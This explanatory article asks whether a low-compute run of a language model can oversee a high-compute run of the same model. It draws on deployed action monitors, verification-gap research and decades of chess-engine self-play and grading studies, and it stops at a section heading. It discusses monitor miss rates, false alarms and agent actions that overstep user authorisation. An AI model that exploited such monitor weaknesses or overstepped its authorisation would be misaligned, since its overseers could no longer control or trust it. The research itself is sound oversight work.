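# Can a model with little inference compute oversee the same model with much more?

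## One model, two budgets: what the question asks

A large language model can use more or less computation to answer the same question. Its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay the same however long it runs. The computation used to run a trained model is called inference compute, and the model's *inference budget* is how much of it the model may use on one task. A larger budget usually produces better answers. That raises a question for scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research concerned with supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors: can a run with a small budget (the *low-budget overseer*) reliably check a run of the same model with a large one (the *high-budget run*)? The *compute gap* is the high-budget run's budget divided by the overseer's. If the overseer uses 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write)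 to check work that took 50,000, the compute gap is 100.

### Ways to spend compute

A model can use more inference compute by writing out more intermediate reasoning steps before answering, or by making many independent attempts and having a vote or a scoring program pick one. Game-playing programs can use it to search. A chess engine with a fixed rule for evaluating positions plays better when it looks further ahead, and its search is naturally measured in nodes, the positions it examines. A budget may therefore be counted in reasoning tokens, samples or search nodes, and a gap in one unit does not convert neatly into another.

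The reasoning-effort setting on commercial models is an everyday example of running the same model with different amounts of compute. OpenAI offers levels from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. Its models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response, billed as output. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* describes the same kind of setting on Claude models as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still thinks about hard problems, but less than at higher effort. Measuring the compute gap between a low-effort overseer and a high-effort run therefore requires counting the tokens.

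In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on four benchmarks at various effort levels. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

The run with more compute may not be the better one. On *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, raising the effort from low to high increased the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol's effort from high to extra high, it solved five command-line tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. They ran each task only once per level, so some of the losses are probably due to chance. Still, an experimenter can't assume that more compute makes a model more capable and has to show that it does in the case at hand.

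### What the two runs share

When a small model oversees a large one, the overseer has less knowledge. It may never have learned the theorem that a proof relies on, and more reasoning won't supply it. A low-budget overseer has the same weights as the run it checks, so it has the same knowledge and much the same tendencies, but less compute to reason with.

Using the same model for both runs helps oversight in two ways. The high-budget run's work need not depend on any knowledge the overseer lacks, and an operator who distrusts a verdict can rerun the overseer with a larger budget. But the two runs also share the model's errors. If the weights encode a false belief about how a programming library behaves, the high-budget run may build on that belief and the overseer may approve the result.

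The two copies may not have quite the "same habits", because developers implement effort in different ways. Sun and colleagues report that Qwen3 enforces a thinking budget by cutting the reasoning off, while the developers of Kimi K3 trained it with a penalty for exceeding a token budget. A model with its reasoning cut off is plainly the same reasoner stopped early, but a model that has learned to act differently at each effort setting is not quite the same reasoner at each one. On a coding benchmark where the project's history happened to contain the correct fix, GPT-5.6-sol looked up that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. A low-effort copy overseeing an extra-high-effort copy would therefore often be checking work done by a method it seldom uses itself.

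### Ranking, verdicts and labels

How good the overseer has to be depends on what someone wants from it. The most forgiving job is an *aggregate ranking*, which orders players or systems by the average of many judgements. Rankings often use Elo ratings, a scale from chess. If A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, then A's expected score against B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

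A player rated 200 points above an opponent should therefore score about 0.76 per game.

An audit needs a *single verdict* on one output, one move or one proof step, so errors can't cancel out. Labels for training are a middle case. Training draws on thousands of judgements, so scattered mistakes partly cancel, but the model learns the mistakes that the overseer makes consistently, and training pushes it towards whatever the overseer wrongly approves (*optimization against the overseer*). The acceptable mix of errors also differs between auditing and training. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes building OpenAI's automated code reviewer separately from the company's training graders. A training grader may be over-sensitive, because catching mistakes matters more in training than avoiding false alarms, but programmers stop using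 a reviewer that raises false alarms.

An overseer's *false acceptance rate* is the share of bad outputs it passes, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of good outputs it flags. How far to trust a flag depends on both rates and on how common bad outputs are. Suppose a high-budget run produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them bad, and the overseer has a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 16 bad outputs and 49 good ones, so about a quarter of its flags are correct.

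| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good outputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only about a quarter of the 65 flagged outputs are bad. Of the 935 that passed, four are bad (0.4%, down from 2% in the original batch), and nothing identifies which four.

The same overseer can rank systems fairly well, but only if its error rates are the same for each. If a second system produces 40 bad outputs per 1,000 and the error rates are unchanged, the overseer flags 80 per 1,000, against 65 for the first system. With 10,000 outputs from each, that difference is far too large to be chance. But if the second system's faults are subtler, so that the overseer catches 40% of them instead of 80%, it flags only 64 per 1,000, and the worse system looks slightly better. More data would not correct this error. One might expect subtler faults from a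 run with more compute.

Companies already deploy overseers that use little inference compute. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides whether a coding agent's next action may go ahead. The model first answers with a single yes-or-no token, and reasons at length only about the actions this first pass flags. The first pass blocked 8.5% of actions in ordinary traffic, which Anthropic counts as false alarms, and missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 real actions that overstepped what the user had authorised. The full pipeline cut false alarms to 0.4% but missed 17% of the overstepping actions. These differences reflect instructions as well as budget, because Anthropic had told the first pass to lean towards blocking. The second pass can also only release actions that the first one flagged, so the higher miss rate doesn't show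 that reasoning made the model a worse judge of danger.

OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its Codex coding agent runs GPT-5.4 Thinking at low reasoning effort. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review and seven were denied. A false alarm rate of 5% would have stopped about 36 of the 720. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour.

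### When checking is cheaper than doing

The hope behind a low-budget overseer is that checking an answer takes less work than producing one. The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a model checks answers to a task and how well it produces them. Sudoku is a common example, which Wei also uses in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A solver may have to try many candidates and backtrack, while checking a filled-in grid means looking once at each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes.

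One failing input proves that a long program has a bug, but a proof that it has none must cover every input. An unsuccessful search may only mean that the bug is somewhere else. Wei adds that following another person's code can take as long as writing one's own, and that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

For one model at two budgets, what counts is how this advantage compares with the compute gap. If checking costs a fiftieth of producing, an overseer at a compute gap of 10 has budget to spare, while at a gap of 1,000 it has a twentieth of what it needs. (Real checking degrades by degrees, and for most tasks nobody knows the ratio in advance.)

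Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into something measurable. Write J(f) for the average quality of the answers that a generator f produces. A verifier g scores each answer, and a weighting rule w turns the scores û_g into a new mix of answers, in the simplest case by discarding those below a threshold. The gap is the improvement:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

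If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 70% of the answers that pass its own filter are right, the gap is ten percentage points. For the smallest models, the gap was zero or negative under nearly every verification method, even though they got a fair number of answers right. When Song and colleagues paired different models as generator and verifier on mathematics problems, the gap grew with the verifier's ability and shrank as the generator got better. This suggests that an overseer with a fixed budget adds less as the high-budget run gets more compute. The experiment doesn't test this, because it varied the model and held the budget fixed, at one verification per answer and no more than 512 tokens. A positive gap is also not guaranteed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work in which the supposed advantage of checking proved fragile with imperfect verifiers, and other work in which models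 were better at producing answers than at checking them.

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from Codex, where the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues took bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varied the new reviewer's inference budget. The reviewer still caught a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used, and extra budget mostly reduced false alarms. This is encouraging for overseers with little compute, with two reservations. As the budget shrank, the catch rate fell faster on code that Codex had written than on code that people had written. And a test set of confirmed bugs contains only bugs that somebody found, so it can't show how many the reviewer and everyone else missed.

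### Why use a weaker overseer at all

An operator with enough compute would give the overseer as much as the run it checks, but often no operator has enough. The post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that oversight is difficult mainly because people cannot spend enough time on each of a great many actions, and less because they could never understand an AI system's action. The budget per action determines how subtle a fault the overseer can find. Speed also matters, because an agent that waits for every verdict gets less done. The post is about human labour, but the same arithmetic applies to compute.

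Using a single model also lets researchers study how well oversight works as the overseer falls further behind. They can set the compute gap wherever they like, rather than testing only the gaps that happen to exist between separate models, and then rerun the overseer at full budget to see what it missed.

The arrangement differs from most proposals for supervising strong systems. Ansh, a researcher writing on LessWrong, sorts those proposals into two families. One makes the overseer more capable than the system it oversees. The other leaves the overseer weak and tries to make the strong model generalise well from its faulty labels. Success in the second family is often measured as performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's ceiling that training closes.

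Iterated amplification, from the first family, is almost the reverse of low-budget oversight, because the overseer is the same model with *more* compute, plus a human. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human expert splits a question into subquestions, several copies of the current model answer them, and the expert combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model supplies the copies for the next round. At each stage, the overseer is "modestly smarter" than the single copy it trains. Christiano and colleagues compare this with AlphaZero, the game-playing program in which a search finds better moves than the neural network alone and the network learns to imitate them. Their experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network,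 with a hand-coded program in place of the human expert. In both iterated amplification and AlphaZero, the training signal comes from a source stronger than the model being trained. A low-budget overseer lacks that advantage and has to rely on checking an answer being easier than producing one.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested human judges under a time limit. They gave participants five minutes to answer questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and let them question an unreliable AI assistant. On this task and on a set of specialised exam questions, the assisted participants beat the assistant alone by about ten percentage points. The judges were people rather than copies of the assistant with a smaller budget, and their handicap was less uniform than a token limit. Without the assistant,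 four of the five people on the reading task averaged 49% in five minutes. The fifth scored 89%, better than the assistant, and Bowman and colleagues left that person out of the results.

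## Chess engines playing themselves with a search handicap

Chess programmers have compared the same program at two inference budgets for more than forty years. They have an engine play a copy of itself that searches less, and the scores, over many thousands of games, show how much playing strength the extra search adds. These results bear on oversight only indirectly, because the low-budget copy plays against the high-budget copy and doesn't check its work.

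### How an engine searches

A conventional engine uses a rule to score positions, with high numbers if White is doing well and low numbers if Black is. To choose a move, it tries each legal move, each reply and so on, and scores the positions at the end of these lines. It then works backwards, assuming that White always picks the move leading to the highest score and Black the one leading to the lowest. This method is called minimax search. A *ply* is one move by one side, so a 6-ply search covers three moves by each player. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, searches to a depth of one ply, then two, then three, until its budget runs out, according to its FAQ.

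White has 20 possible first moves, and most later positions offer more. Even at millions of positions per second, an engine that examined every line would reach at most 8 or 10 plies. Engines instead drop lines that look bad, search doubtful ones less deeply, and follow some important ones, such as those with checks, beyond the nominal depth. "Depth 12" therefore means only that the engine has finished its twelfth round of deepening.

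For this reason, a ply does not correspond to a fixed amount of compute. Around 1980, people commonly assumed that each extra ply multiplied the work by about 5.5. According to the Stockfish project's page *Useful data*, Stockfish 17 examines 3,634 nodes to reach depth 10 from the starting position and 631,058 to reach depth 20, a factor of about 1.7 per ply. A one-ply handicap can therefore mean a more than fivefold difference in compute on one engine and a less than twofold difference on another.

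Engines modelled on AlphaZero search differently. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move, called the policy, and an estimate of the game's outcome, called the value. The search then makes many passes through a growing tree of positions. On each pass, it starts from the current position s and at every step follows the move a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

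Here Q is the average value that earlier passes found for the move, P is the network's probability for it, N(s) and N(s, a) count the earlier passes through the position and the move, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but that few passes have tried. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the engine updates the averages along the path. A move that wins a pawn may be the favourite at first, then lose that place when later passes find a dangerous reply. Each pass adds one *visit* to each position it goes through, and the budget is the number of passes, or searches, per move. With no search, the engine plays the move to which the network gives the highest probability.

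### Belle

Ken Thompson pioneered handicap matches with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. In an experiment he published in 1982, each version of Belle played 20 games against a version that searched one ply deeper, at depths from 3 to 8 plies. The 3-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the 4-ply version, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the 5-ply version. The average gain was 246 Elo per ply, which gives the deeper searcher an expected score of about 0.80. A year later, Condon and Thompson published a larger experiment in which versions searching from 4 to 9 plies all played each other, and the gain was 217 Elo per ply.

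Most people expected each extra ply to help less than the one before. The first experiment showed no such decline, but 20 games are too few to tell whether there is one. If the deeper version scores 80% over 20 games, the standard error is about nine percentage points, so the 95% range for its true score is roughly 62% to 98%, or an advantage of about 90 to more than 600 Elo. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reviewed the two Belle experiments and five later ones. He concluded that none of them measured the differences in strength with any confidence, and estimated that a convincing test needed at least 1,000 games per match. Two of the five later experiments varied compute directly instead of depth. The engine TechMate gained 156 Elo per doubling of its time, and Zugzwang, run on increasing numbers of processors, gained 109 per doubling of speed.

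### Fritz 6, one ply at a time

Heinz then ran such a test with Fritz 6, a leading commercial engine. In each of seven matches, a copy with a depth limit of X+1 plies played a copy with a limit of X. The copies had identical settings and the same amount of memory, and they played each opening twice with colours reversed. In a separate calibration match, two equal 8-ply copies played each other, and White scored 52%. Heinz first reported 17,150 games and later extended every match to 3,000, for a total of 24,000. Haworth (2002), in *Self-play*, reprinted the full results and analysed them again:

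| Depths in plies | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Deeper copy lost | Deeper copy's score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 0.71 | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 0.73 | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 0.69 | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 0.68 | 134 |
| 10 v 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 0.66 | 115 |
| 11 v 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 0.63 | 92 |
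| 12 v 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 0.62 | 84 |

Searching 7 plies instead of 6 added 169 Elo, while searching 12 instead of 11 added 84. The deeper copy's expected score per game fell from 0.73 to 0.62. As search depth increased, the deeper copy won less often and drew more, but did not lose more often. The extra draws don't account for the whole decline, because the deeper copy's share of the games that had a winner also fell, from 85% to 75%.

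Heinz's statistics counted two draws as a win plus a loss, which overstates the noise. If s is the average score and d the share of draws, the variance of a single game's result is

s(1 − s) − d/4

and not s(1 − s). In the match between 12 and 11 plies, this correction cuts the variance from 0.236 to 0.103. With it, Haworth found the overall decline certain to better than 99.9%, although confidence in the last small drop, from 92 Elo to 84, was only about 90%. Haworth had no explanation for the flat loss rate. Also open was whether the deeper copy's score would eventually sink to one half or level off somewhere above it.

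### Doubling the clock

Later matches limited thinking time instead of search depth. In October 2021, copies of Stockfish 14 averaging 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds per move played one another, as did copies of Komodo Dragon 2.5, the other top engine of the time, for 10,000 games in all. Successive doublings of time raised Stockfish's rating by 37, 35, 15 and 27 points, or 114 in total, and Dragon's by 55, 47, 44 and 34, or 180 in total. About nine in ten games between the 8-second and 16-second copies were draws.

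The 1-second copy scored 33% against the 16-second copy with Stockfish and 26% with Dragon, so the weaker copy was still competitive despite a 16-fold compute gap.

Matches with similar scores can have very different numbers of wins, draws and losses. *Useful data* includes an older match in which one copy of Stockfish had eight times as much time as the other and scored 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Fritz scored at 7 plies against 6. But the Stockfish copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost only 5, whereas the deeper Fritz lost nearly one game in ten. An Elo gap alone therefore doesn't measure how often the low-budget copy takes advantage of a serious mistake by the high-budget one.

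### From no search to 100,000 searches

The widest range of budgets comes from Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*. Braun trained a small AlphaZero-style network of 6.32 million parameters for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. The finished network, with its weights frozen, then played at five search budgets against Stockfish 13 with fixed node limits:

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
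|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The weights never changed, so the whole gain of 1,593 points came from inference compute. Half of it came from the first hundred searches. The last tenfold increase added 137 points, or about 41 per doubling. At the two largest budgets, the engine examined several lines in parallel, which slightly weakens its play, so the table somewhat understates what the same number of searches could achieve one at a time.

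In a separate sweep, Braun held the network and the opponent fixed and varied only the number of visits. The score rose from 0.318 at 200 visits to 0.748 at 1,600, and the fitted trend over the middle and upper part of that range was about 81 Elo per doubling. At that rate, by the Elo formula, a copy with twice the visits would score about 0.61 against the other copy.

What would happen if the network without search played the same network with 100,000 searches? Counting the first as a single network evaluation, the compute gap is about 100,000. For a rating difference of 1,593, the Elo formula gives the weaker copy

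1 / (1 + 10^(1593/400)) ≈ 0.0001

points per game, or about one point in 10,000 games.

That number is unreliable because Braun never played the match, and each rating comes from only 100 games against a Stockfish opponent whose own rating came from an older calibration curve. At 100 searches per move, the two Stockfish opponents Braun used gave ratings 128 points apart. A 200-point error in the gap of 1,593 would change the estimate to one point in 3,000 games if the true gap is smaller, or one in 30,000 if it is larger.

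A bigger difficulty is that these matches hardly test the formula's assumption about how scores behave at extreme gaps. In the ten matches behind Braun's ratings, every score lay between 0.27 and 0.70. When one side is overwhelmingly stronger, the weaker side's few points may depend on drawish openings or accidental repetitions, which the formula doesn't model. Over small ranges, ratings add up tolerably well. The four matches between Dragon copies one doubling apart imply a total gap of 154 Elo, and the direct match between 1 and 16 seconds gave 185. But that compute gap is only 16-fold, so the agreement is weak evidence about a gap thousands of times larger. The copy without search would surely lose nearly every game.

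### Why the gap narrows in chess

A chess move can at best preserve the best result the position allows, which from a balanced start seems to be a draw. As both copies approach perfect play, extra search more often replaces one adequate move with another. According to Stockfish's FAQ, top engines of similar strength draw nearly 100% of their games from balanced openings, especially with plenty of time. In the FAQ's example, an engine that wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79 is clearly better than its opponent but leads by only about 60 Elo.

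If the ceiling explains the narrowing, an engine further below it should keep gaining from search. Fruit 2.1, rated about 2,700, went through the same clock doublings as Stockfish 14 and gained 121, 114, 124 and 112 Elo, with no clear decline. It drew only about 40% of those games.

Heinz recounts an experiment in which Hyatt and Newborn ran the engine Crafty on 347 positions and counted how often an extra ply changed its chosen move. The rate stayed at around 15% to 17% from 9 to 14 plies. Deeper search therefore kept changing Crafty's moves at depths where it was changing the results of Fritz's matches less and less. The two findings concern different engines, but they are consistent if many of the later changes make little difference to the outcome.

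Some of the narrowing also comes from how people measure the rating gap. On the Stockfish project's page, Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 with equal time by 164 Elo when games start from openings that favour one side, but by only 72 when they start from balanced ones. Balanced openings produce more draws, which shrink the gap. A different measure, which takes games in pairs with colours reversed and ignores the pairs that end level, gives 221 for the unbalanced openings and 205 for the balanced ones. But the narrowing still appears with unbalanced openings, where 20% more time was worth 38 Elo to Stockfish 7 and only about 25 to the much stronger Stockfish 15.

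Self-play may err in the other direction and overstate the value of search. Chess programmers commonly believe that extra search gains an engine more rating points against a copy of itself than against other opponents. This is probably because both copies evaluate positions by the same rule. The deeper copy finds most of what the shallower one finds, and more, so its extra search translates directly into wins. An unrelated engine evaluates positions differently and can create problems that an extra ply doesn't solve. The size of the effect was still unresolved when Heinz wrote. Braun's ratings avoid it because the opponent was always Stockfish.

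When a model oversees a copy of itself, that copy is the relevant opponent, so this inflation is less of a concern. But the two copies share an evaluation rule. If both overvalue the same kind of position, neither will reliably exploit the other's mistake, and the mistake may not show up in the match score.

### Tasks without chess's ceiling

We should not expect the same narrowing from a language model that writes proofs or software. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) compared several board games. In Othello and checkers, each additional ply helped less than the last. In chess, a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent kept scoring about 80%. They argued that returns diminish in chess too, but that programs searching up to 9 plies made so many errors that the effect did not show. Heinz doubted that their evidence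 would survive a strict statistical test, though the steady gains of Fruit 2.1 fit their explanation.

If that explanation is right, the size of the gap depends on how close the program already is to the best possible performance. A model that still fails often may keep gaining from each doubling, as Belle seemed to. Many tasks also have no equivalent of a draw. In mathematics, both runs succeed on an easy problem and the gap disappears, but on a hard problem the high-budget run may find a proof while the low-budget run finds nothing, and there are always harder problems. The fall from 169 Elo to 84 was measured for Fritz 6 playing chess at those depths, so it doesn't show how quickly a compute gap would stop mattering for other programs or tasks.

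### Playing a move and judging one

Match results are also a poor guide to how often the two copies disagree about a move. Fritz's games lasted about 65 moves on average, and one bad move can decide a game. If one player makes a decisive error on 1% of moves and another on 2%, then over 65 moves the first has a 48% chance of making at least one and the second has a 73% chance. Their results would clearly differ, even though both avoid decisive errors on at least 98% of moves. A copy that loses most of its games may still judge most of its opponent's moves correctly.

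A match score doesn't show whether an engine with a shallow search can check the moves of one that searches deeper. Suppose White can force checkmate in five moves, starting with a queen sacrifice. The mate takes nine plies, so an engine that examines every line to 8 plies will not find it when choosing White's move. Once White has played the sacrifice, only eight plies remain, and the same engine can confirm that it wins. An engine limited to 6 plies would still see only the loss of the queen and mark the sacrifice as a blunder until two more plies had been played. In a match, both engines would miss the sacrifice, and both would lose to an opponent that found it.

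## A shallow chess engine grading stronger players

In 2006, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko published a comparison of fourteen world chess champions. They used the engine Crafty to grade the champions' moves, which is closer to an overseer's job than playing a match. Crafty's rating was only about 2,620, lower than many of the players' ratings, and readers objected that such a weak program could not judge them. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) tested this objection by checking whether the ranking of the champions stayed the same at other search depths. Guid and Bratko then used stronger engines in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*.

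These studies use one engine at several inference budgets to grade human players. The results therefore show how little search a grader needs, but they are weaker evidence of how well the engine would grade a copy of itself.

### Scoring the champions

*Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, Guid's doctoral thesis (2010), describes the method in full. The games came from world championship matches between 1886 and 2006. Grading began at move 12, because engines evaluate openings poorly and later champions had much more opening theory available. Crafty searched each position to every depth from 2 to 12 plies. At the end of each line it ran a *quiescence search*, which follows captures and similar forcing moves until the position is calm enough to evaluate. The analysis took 36 computers more than ten days.

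At each depth, Crafty gave one value to the move it ranked best and another to the move the champion had played. A player's score is the average difference over the N moves graded:

score = (1/N) · Σ |E(best move) − E(move played)|

The values are in pawns, and lower scores are better. Guid and Bratko left out positions where both values were more than two pawns from zero. A player who is winning easily often picks a safe move over the strongest one, and a player who is losing may gamble on a trap.

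At 12 plies, the scores ran from 0.101 for José Raúl Capablanca, the third champion, to 0.226 for Wilhelm Steinitz, the first.

### What stayed the same

Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz kept their places relative to the other champions at every depth. Even a search of two or three plies, plus quiescence search, ranked the players rather well. To test how much the scores depended on the choice of positions, Guid and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 500 positions per champion and recalculated the scores at each depth. Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth.

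The middle of the ranking was less certain. The difference in scores was statistically significant for only 48 of the 91 possible pairs among the fourteen champions. The number of positions per player also varied, from about 600 for Bobby Fischer to more than 5,000 each for Mikhail Botvinnik and Anatoly Karpov.

Three stronger engines, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, gave similar results. Versions of these engines were rated roughly 300 to 550 points above Crafty on a Swedish rating list. Each engine graded at least 1,000 positions from Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz, and more than 20,000 from the other champions as a control group. At every depth, all three engines ranked Capablanca first, then the control group, Euwe and Steinitz. Rybka 3 later graded all fourteen champions at depths up to 10 plies, and its ranking closely resembled Crafty's.

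A separate analysis by Charles Sullivan ranked the champions somewhat differently. It covered 617,446 positions from their whole careers and compared their best ten-year periods. Sullivan also limited the engine by time rather than depth, so the two rankings are hard to compare.

### What changed

The scores depended on which engine did the grading and how deeply it searched. They tended to fall as the search went from very shallow to moderately deep, and the two versions of Rybka gave averages quite different from Crafty's. A score measures only how far a player's moves are from one engine's choices at one depth, so Guid and Bratko reject some readers' conclusion that Garry Kasparov's score of 0.13 meant Crafty would gain a pawn on him every eight moves.

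Some players' ranks also differed between engines. Crafty put Karpov ahead of Kasparov at every depth, and Rybka 3 always put them the other way round. Fischer was eleventh under Crafty at 12 plies but did significantly better under Rybka 3. Guid and Bratko concluded that an engine's style may favour certain players, though only to a limited extent.

Capablanca also benefited from easy positions. Guid and Bratko estimated a position's difficulty by having Crafty search it to increasing depths. Each time another ply changed the engine's best move, they added the difference in value between the new best move and the second best. A position gets a high total if deeper search keeps finding clearly better moves. The measure seems sensible, since the champions made larger errors in positions with higher totals. Capablanca faced far fewer difficult positions than Mikhail Tal, a famously aggressive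 player.

Guid and Bratko then estimated how each champion would have scored if all of them had faced Capablanca's mix of difficulty, or Tal's:

| Champion | Own positions | Capablanca's mix | Tal's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.118 |
| Kramnik | 0.107 | 0.099 | 0.109 |
| Karpov | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Kasparov | 0.130 | 0.124 | 0.133 |
| Tal | 0.146 | 0.140 | 0.149 |
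| Fischer | 0.154 | 0.133 | 0.137 |
| Euwe | 0.173 | 0.166 | 0.183 |
| Steinitz | 0.226 | 0.211 | 0.228 |

Vladimir Kramnik moves ahead of Capablanca with either mix. Fischer climbs from eleventh of the fourteen players to ninth with Capablanca's mix and fifth with Tal's. An overseer comparing AI systems would face the same problem if one of them took on harder tasks, and giving the overseer more compute would not by itself make the comparison fair.

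### Why averages survive weak judging

Suppose Crafty's estimate of the loss on each move equals the true loss plus a constant bias b and a random error with standard deviation σ. If the random errors are independent, the average over N moves is off by b plus a random error of about σ/√N.

Let σ be half a pawn, which is several times larger than the gap between the best and worst champions. Over 500 moves by each player, the random error in one player's average shrinks to about 0.022, and the error in the difference between two players to about 0.032. Capablanca and Steinitz are 0.125 apart, nearly four times that, so even this noisy grader can distinguish them. Karpov and Kasparov are only 0.0023 apart. Crafty would have to grade nearly 380,000 moves by each of them for that gap to reach twice its standard error.

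Grading more moves doesn't reduce the bias b. As with the catch rates in the earlier audit example, this bias distorts a ranking only if it differs between players, for instance if Crafty overestimated attacking players' errors by an extra 0.03 pawns per move.

Guid looked for unequal biases by treating each champion's 12-ply score as the true one. The shallower searches were off by nearly the same amount for every champion, which is good evidence that less search did not favour anyone. This test can't detect a bias that Crafty also has at 12 plies. The two engines were each consistent across depths but ranked Karpov and Kasparov in opposite orders by this measure, which suggests that such biases exist.

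Guid also explains with a small model how a grader can rank players who are better than itself. Player A finds the best move in 90% of positions, B in 80% and C in 70%. The engine grading them finds it in only 70%. Each position has ten inferior moves, and whoever goes wrong picks one of them at random. The engine gives credit when the player's move matches its own choice, which happens when both are right or when both make the same mistake. If the player is right with probability P and the engine with probability Q, the share of moves that earn credit is

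P·Q + (1 − P)(1 − Q)/10

The engine gives A 63.3%, B 56.6% and C 49.9%. All three figures are far too low, but the order is correct, and C gets no advantage from being exactly as strong as the engine. With enough positions, any engine that does better than picking among the eleven moves at random ranks them correctly.

A worse grader needs more data. A perfect grader would need about 100 positions each from A and B to separate them by two standard errors. The engine that is right 70% of the time would need about 430 from each, and one that is right 20% of the time would need about 8,300.

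In the model, the players' mistakes are independent of the engine's. That is a fair approximation for Capablanca and Crafty, but not for two runs of the same model. In the extreme case, where C is an exact copy of the engine and makes the same mistakes in the same positions, C scores 100%, while A, the best player, still scores 63.3%. A high-budget run would fall in between, because more search corrects some of the overseer's mistakes but not others.

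### Judging one move

The average can be right even when many of the judgements behind it are wrong. At 12 plies, the champions played Crafty's first choice in only 48% to 59% of positions. Tigran Petrosian had the lowest rate, below even Steinitz, but he ranked sixth by average loss, while Steinitz ranked last. Petrosian's positions tended to offer a second-best move almost as good as the best, so differing from Crafty added little to his average loss.

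Guid was more careful about individual errors and used only the 12-ply search to count blunders (moves that lost about a pawn or more), because detecting blunders depends on the engine's strength.

A position from the 1961 match between Botvinnik and Tal shows how much an engine's verdict on a move can depend on search depth. Tal, playing Black, moved a knight to c7 and later won. Crafty chose other moves, usually a bishop capture on d5, at every depth from 2 to 11 plies, and chose Tal's move only at 12. It still chose the capture at 11 plies, so a grader that stopped there would have ranked the capture above Tal's move.

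Such changes are common. Heinz (1999) repeated Hyatt and Newborn's experiment with a different engine, DarkThought. It searched 343 positions to a depth of 14 plies, and Heinz recorded how often each extra ply changed the chosen move. The results for *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*, *Experimental Results for the Middlegame Positions* and *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions* add up to these rates:

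| Newly completed ply | Positions where the chosen move changed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% |
| 6 | 24.5% |
| 9 | 21.6% |
| 12 | 15.5% |
| 14 | 13.7% |

Many of the changes were harmless. Two moves of nearly equal value may alternate in first place, and some engines switch between moves at odd and even depths. But at the 14th ply, about a third of the changes were to a move that DarkThought had not ranked first at any shallower depth. This happened in 16 of the 343 positions, or nearly 5%.

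Guid and Bratko ran the same kind of test on more than 40,000 positions. Searching the 12th ply changed Crafty's chosen move in 23% of the positions that its 12-ply search valued at between zero and one pawn, and in 18% of those with an advantage of two pawns or more. For the stronger Rybka 2, the figures were 19% and 12%. Stronger engines changed their choices less often, but a stable choice isn't necessarily good, since, as Guid points out, a program that always played the alphabetically first legal move would never change its choice.

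Braun made the comparison at a larger compute gap, about 17 times. With 600 visits, Braun's network chose the same best move as its own 10,000-visit search in 72.4% of positions. If an overseer with 600 visits flagged every move that differed from its own choice, it would flag more than a quarter of the 10,000-visit search's moves, or about 18 in a game where that search played 65 moves. Most of those flags would probably be false alarms, because the longer search is much stronger.

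The overseer could instead flag only moves that seem to lose a lot, as Guid did when counting blunders. That would remove the disagreements over nearly equal moves, but it would not help where the shallow search badly misjudges the position.

### Knowing when to search longer

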